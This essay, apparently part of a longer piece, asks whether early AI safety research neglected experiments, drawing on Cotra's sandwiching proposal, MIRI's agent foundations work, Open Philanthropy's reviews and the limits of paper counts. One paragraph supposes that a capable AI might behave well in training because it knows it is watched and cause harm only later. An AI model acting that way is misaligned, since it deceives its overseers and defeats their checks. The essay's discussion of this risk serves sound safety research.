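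The answer depends heavily on which experiments people have in mind, as a proposal from early 2021 shows. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wrote "The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models", one of the highlights in Alignment Newsletter's *The case for practicing alignment work on GPT-3*. She pointed out that GPT-3 had been trained on enough text about illness that it might be able to give better medical advice than strangers on the internet, but that it tended to imitate those strangers instead. She wanted researchers to find ways of getting the best advice it could give, even when it had learned more about a subject than the people training it knew.

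She suggested an experiment she called sandwiching. Researchers would train a model to write short computer programs, using feedback from expert programmers. They would then try to reach the same standard with feedback from people who couldn't code, perhaps by giving them other models to explain the programs or dividing the work into smaller questions. If this worked, it would suggest a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

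Cotra said this kind of research had only very recently become possible, and mostly at companies. She guessed it needed models with far more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). GPT-2's largest version, from 2019, had only about 1.5 billion, so by her standard researchers could not have missed this opportunity in 2016 or 2017. She said she broadly supported two kinds of experiment that people were already doing, on small artificial environments and on the robustness and interpretability of ordinary neural networks.

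The history of learning from human feedback is evidence against the claim that researchers could learn nothing from weak systems, since a method later used for ChatGPT began with video games and simulated robots. But the example is famous because it worked. A fairer test would be to take every safety experiment from, say, 2016 to 2018 and count how many contributed to methods that people used later. This would first require a fairly complete list of those experiments.

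Another way to judge neglect is by how quickly researchers responded to new opportunities. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and Ziegler and colleagues published their work on training it with human feedback seven months later, in September. That was quick, but they worked at OpenAI, and the delay for people elsewhere may have been much longer.

Cotra also tried to estimate what would have happened without Christiano, who led the 2020 project that trained language models to write better summaries. She thought it reasonably likely that no paper of similar scale and quality would have appeared for another year or so. A claim about missed opportunities requires this kind of judgement. Her estimate suggests that even an experiment with obvious commercial uses could depend on one person deciding to do it, so there may have been others that nobody ran.

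A better argument for theory than the weakness of early systems is that experiments on weak systems might never show the most dangerous failures. A sufficiently capable AI might behave well in training because it knew that people were watching, and cause harm only later. Cotra was very uncertain how far her proposal would help with this, but she hoped that milder versions would appear first, where researchers could study them safely. If they don't, more experiments in the early years would have done little to reduce the worst risk, and theory may have been the better use of people's time even if most of it failed.

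Not everyone at the time agreed that experiments were the neglected part. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published in November 2020, Andrew Critch scored various fields out of ten for neglect, based on whether each had made adequate technical progress rather than how much people talked about it. The fields included agent foundations and out-of-distribution robustness (keeping a model reliable on inputs unlike those it learned from).

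| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Critch thought the theoretical field was both more neglected and somewhat more helpful. He called the scores entirely subjective, and he assigned those for 2015 with five years' hindsight. But he had considered the opportunities in both fields, and his conclusion was quite different from Belrose's. Counting papers on the two subjects could not have proved him wrong, because whether progress is "adequate" depends on how much the problem needs.

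Researchers can also have good reasons to leave a subject alone. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors rated the problems in their 2021 research agenda for importance, tractability and neglectedness. In issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks remarked that inverse reinforcement learning, once very popular, had become neglected, possibly because it was hard to make progress on. A fall in the number of papers on it might mean researchers had overlooked it, or that they had tried it and sensibly moved on.

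### Did researchers pay experiments too little attention?

Shah chose what to bring to other researchers' attention, so his newsletter is direct evidence on this question. In 2021 he highlighted Cotra's proposal. Cotra argued for doing experiments but reported none, so the proposal would not count as empirical under either the strict or the lenient rule. It shows that experiments on large models were a prominent subject of discussion by then, and that a well-informed person thought the field should be doing more of them.

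In the small sample from autumn 2018, Shah gave theory less attention than experiments, since he summarised none of the items under agent foundations. We can't tell from the newsletter how much he influenced other researchers.

Someone with the full archive could make a better test by comparing the technical highlights with all the technical items. If 30% of a year's technical items reported experiments but 45% of its technical highlights did, Shah would have been giving experiments extra prominence. This comparison would still reflect his taste, but it doesn't require an estimate of everything the field published, because both figures come from the same set of items.

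Attention to a line of research does not imply approval of it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI's agent foundations research. Daniel Dewey, a staff member at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and Open Philanthropy asked eight outside academics and several technical advisers for reviews. It did not thoroughly review MIRI's newer machine learning agenda because there was very little work to look at. Theory therefore got nearly all the attention, but the resulting assessment was mostly critical.

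### Who is supposed to have neglected them?

The charge is most plausible against MIRI. In the samples from Larks's reviews, none of its nine technical papers from 2016 or its six from 2017 counts as empirical, even under the lenient rule. When Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all five came from agent foundations. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a computer can reason reliably about programs similar to itself.

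But a small institute that specialises is not necessarily neglecting everything else. Open Philanthropy saw some value in MIRI being unusual, because MIRI might notice ways that standard approaches could fail. It also doubted that MIRI would be as well placed to do research that overlapped with ordinary machine learning. MIRI did try to broaden its work, announcing in May 2016 that its researchers would spend a significant fraction of their time on safe designs based on current machine learning, but the later lists show few published results of this kind.

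Criticism of MIRI easily turns into criticism of the whole field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is a set of interviews with people in AI safety, many of whom criticised MIRI. None of the MIRI team members the interviewer approached were available, and the interviewer warned that MIRI had not had much chance to give its side. The interviews show that MIRI had many critics by 2024, but they can't show what most researchers had been doing eight years earlier.

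The funders had doubts about theory at the time. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and began to increase its giving considerably. Its advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's agent foundations work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more full-time researchers. It recommended $500,000 instead, and one of its reasons for giving anything was that MIRI's new machine learning agenda might turn out better.

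That assessment was far from certain. Of the four technical advisers it named, Christiano had been thinking about these problems the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. The other three were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all machine learning researchers. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion with its staff. If MIRI was right, we can't infer much about the quality of its research from the lukewarm reviews, but they are still good evidence that a major funder was not simply assuming that theory was the way forward.

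Open Philanthropy (2017) reports that it had earlier contributed $1,186,000 to a broader programme, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for research proposals on making AI robust and beneficial. That is more than twice the 2016 grant to MIRI, and about a sixth of the roughly $7 million in grants the institute recommended. Finding out how much of the money funded experiments would require classifying the projects by method.

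When the field is defined most broadly, there is little sign that researchers preferred abstract theory. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reported that most of the peer-reviewed research they surveyed was pragmatic and that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. Pragmatic research isn't necessarily experimental, and their survey excluded internet forums, where much of the theory appeared. But a critic who says that "AI safety research" neglected practical work needs to explain why these papers don't count.

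Machine learning researchers who took no interest in safety could also have run experiments. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's communication style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. If so, the emphasis on theory may have reduced the number of experiments by putting off the people best able to run them. Publication records can't show whether this happened, because nobody can list the papers those researchers would otherwise have written.

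### Why papers are a poor measure of effort

Belrose's complaint is about how people spent their time, and a paper can represent anything from a few days' work to several years', while a forum post may take an afternoon. Open Philanthropy had the impression that the MIRI results it had reviewed together amounted to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Those results came from at least six people, so neither the number of papers nor the number of authors would have been a good guide to how much they achieved.

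The same results are awkward to count. One was an unpublished draft. "Inductive Coherence", another, had previously appeared as "Uniform Coherence". A third, on logical induction, had not been written up, although MIRI thought it more impressive than its older work. Someone listing results in the summer of 2016 could have counted the retitled paper twice and missed the one on logical induction.

Experiments cause similar problems. One long project can lead to several publications, as with OpenAI's Circuits articles, while another may lead to only one paper, even though a large team spent months building software that never appears in any list.

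The table below shows how much this could matter for the samples from 2017 and 2021. The differences in labour are invented.

| Sample | Strictly empirical share of papers | Share of labour if an empirical paper takes three times as long | Share of labour if the other papers take twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (5 of 20) | 25% | 50% | 14% |
| 2021 (6 of 15) | 40% | 67% | 25% |

These errors can combine with uneven coverage. Suppose that in 2017 empirical papers took three times as much labour as other papers, and Larks listed half as large a share of them. The five he listed would then represent ten papers, which together took as much labour as 30 of the others. Empirical work would account for two-thirds of the labour, although it made up a quarter of the papers in the sample.

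Computing power is an even worse measure, because one training run can outweigh everything else. Ngo reports that OpenAI used 10,000 specialised processors to train GPT-3, and that Amodei justified making its language models larger partly by arguing that this would help alignment research. Counting that run as safety work would make nearly all of the field's computing empirical, while leaving it out would make the total tiny. Theorists use hardly any computing, so neither total could be used to estimate how many of them there were.

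Staff records would bring the count closer to what Belrose describes, because they would show how many people worked mainly on theory each year and how many trained models, including people whose research was never published. Job titles would not be enough, since an engineer at MIRI and a safety researcher at DeepMind might each do both kinds of work. Companies would also have to say which staff they regarded as working on safety.

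Funding records could give rough staff numbers. Nate Soares of MIRI told Open Philanthropy that $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and operations staff. That is about $180,000 to $310,000 per researcher. An experimental group would also have to pay for computing, so equal budgets would not mean equal numbers of people.

Funding totals also depend on which spending is included. Cotra guessed in 2021 that spending on all projects that trained AI systems with human demonstrations or feedback might be as high as hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while other alignment research received tens of millions. Most of the larger sum would have been commercial. Including that sum would make experiments look dominant, though few of the people spending it were trying to reduce the risks from transformative AI.

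Records of how individual researchers spent each week would be the most useful. They could show whether someone who published only theorems had spent half the year on failed experiments, or whether someone who published one experimental paper had spent most of the year in forum discussions. Researchers could try to reconstruct this from old calendars and code repositories. If they relied on memory, hindsight would bias their answers, as it does the rest of the dispute.
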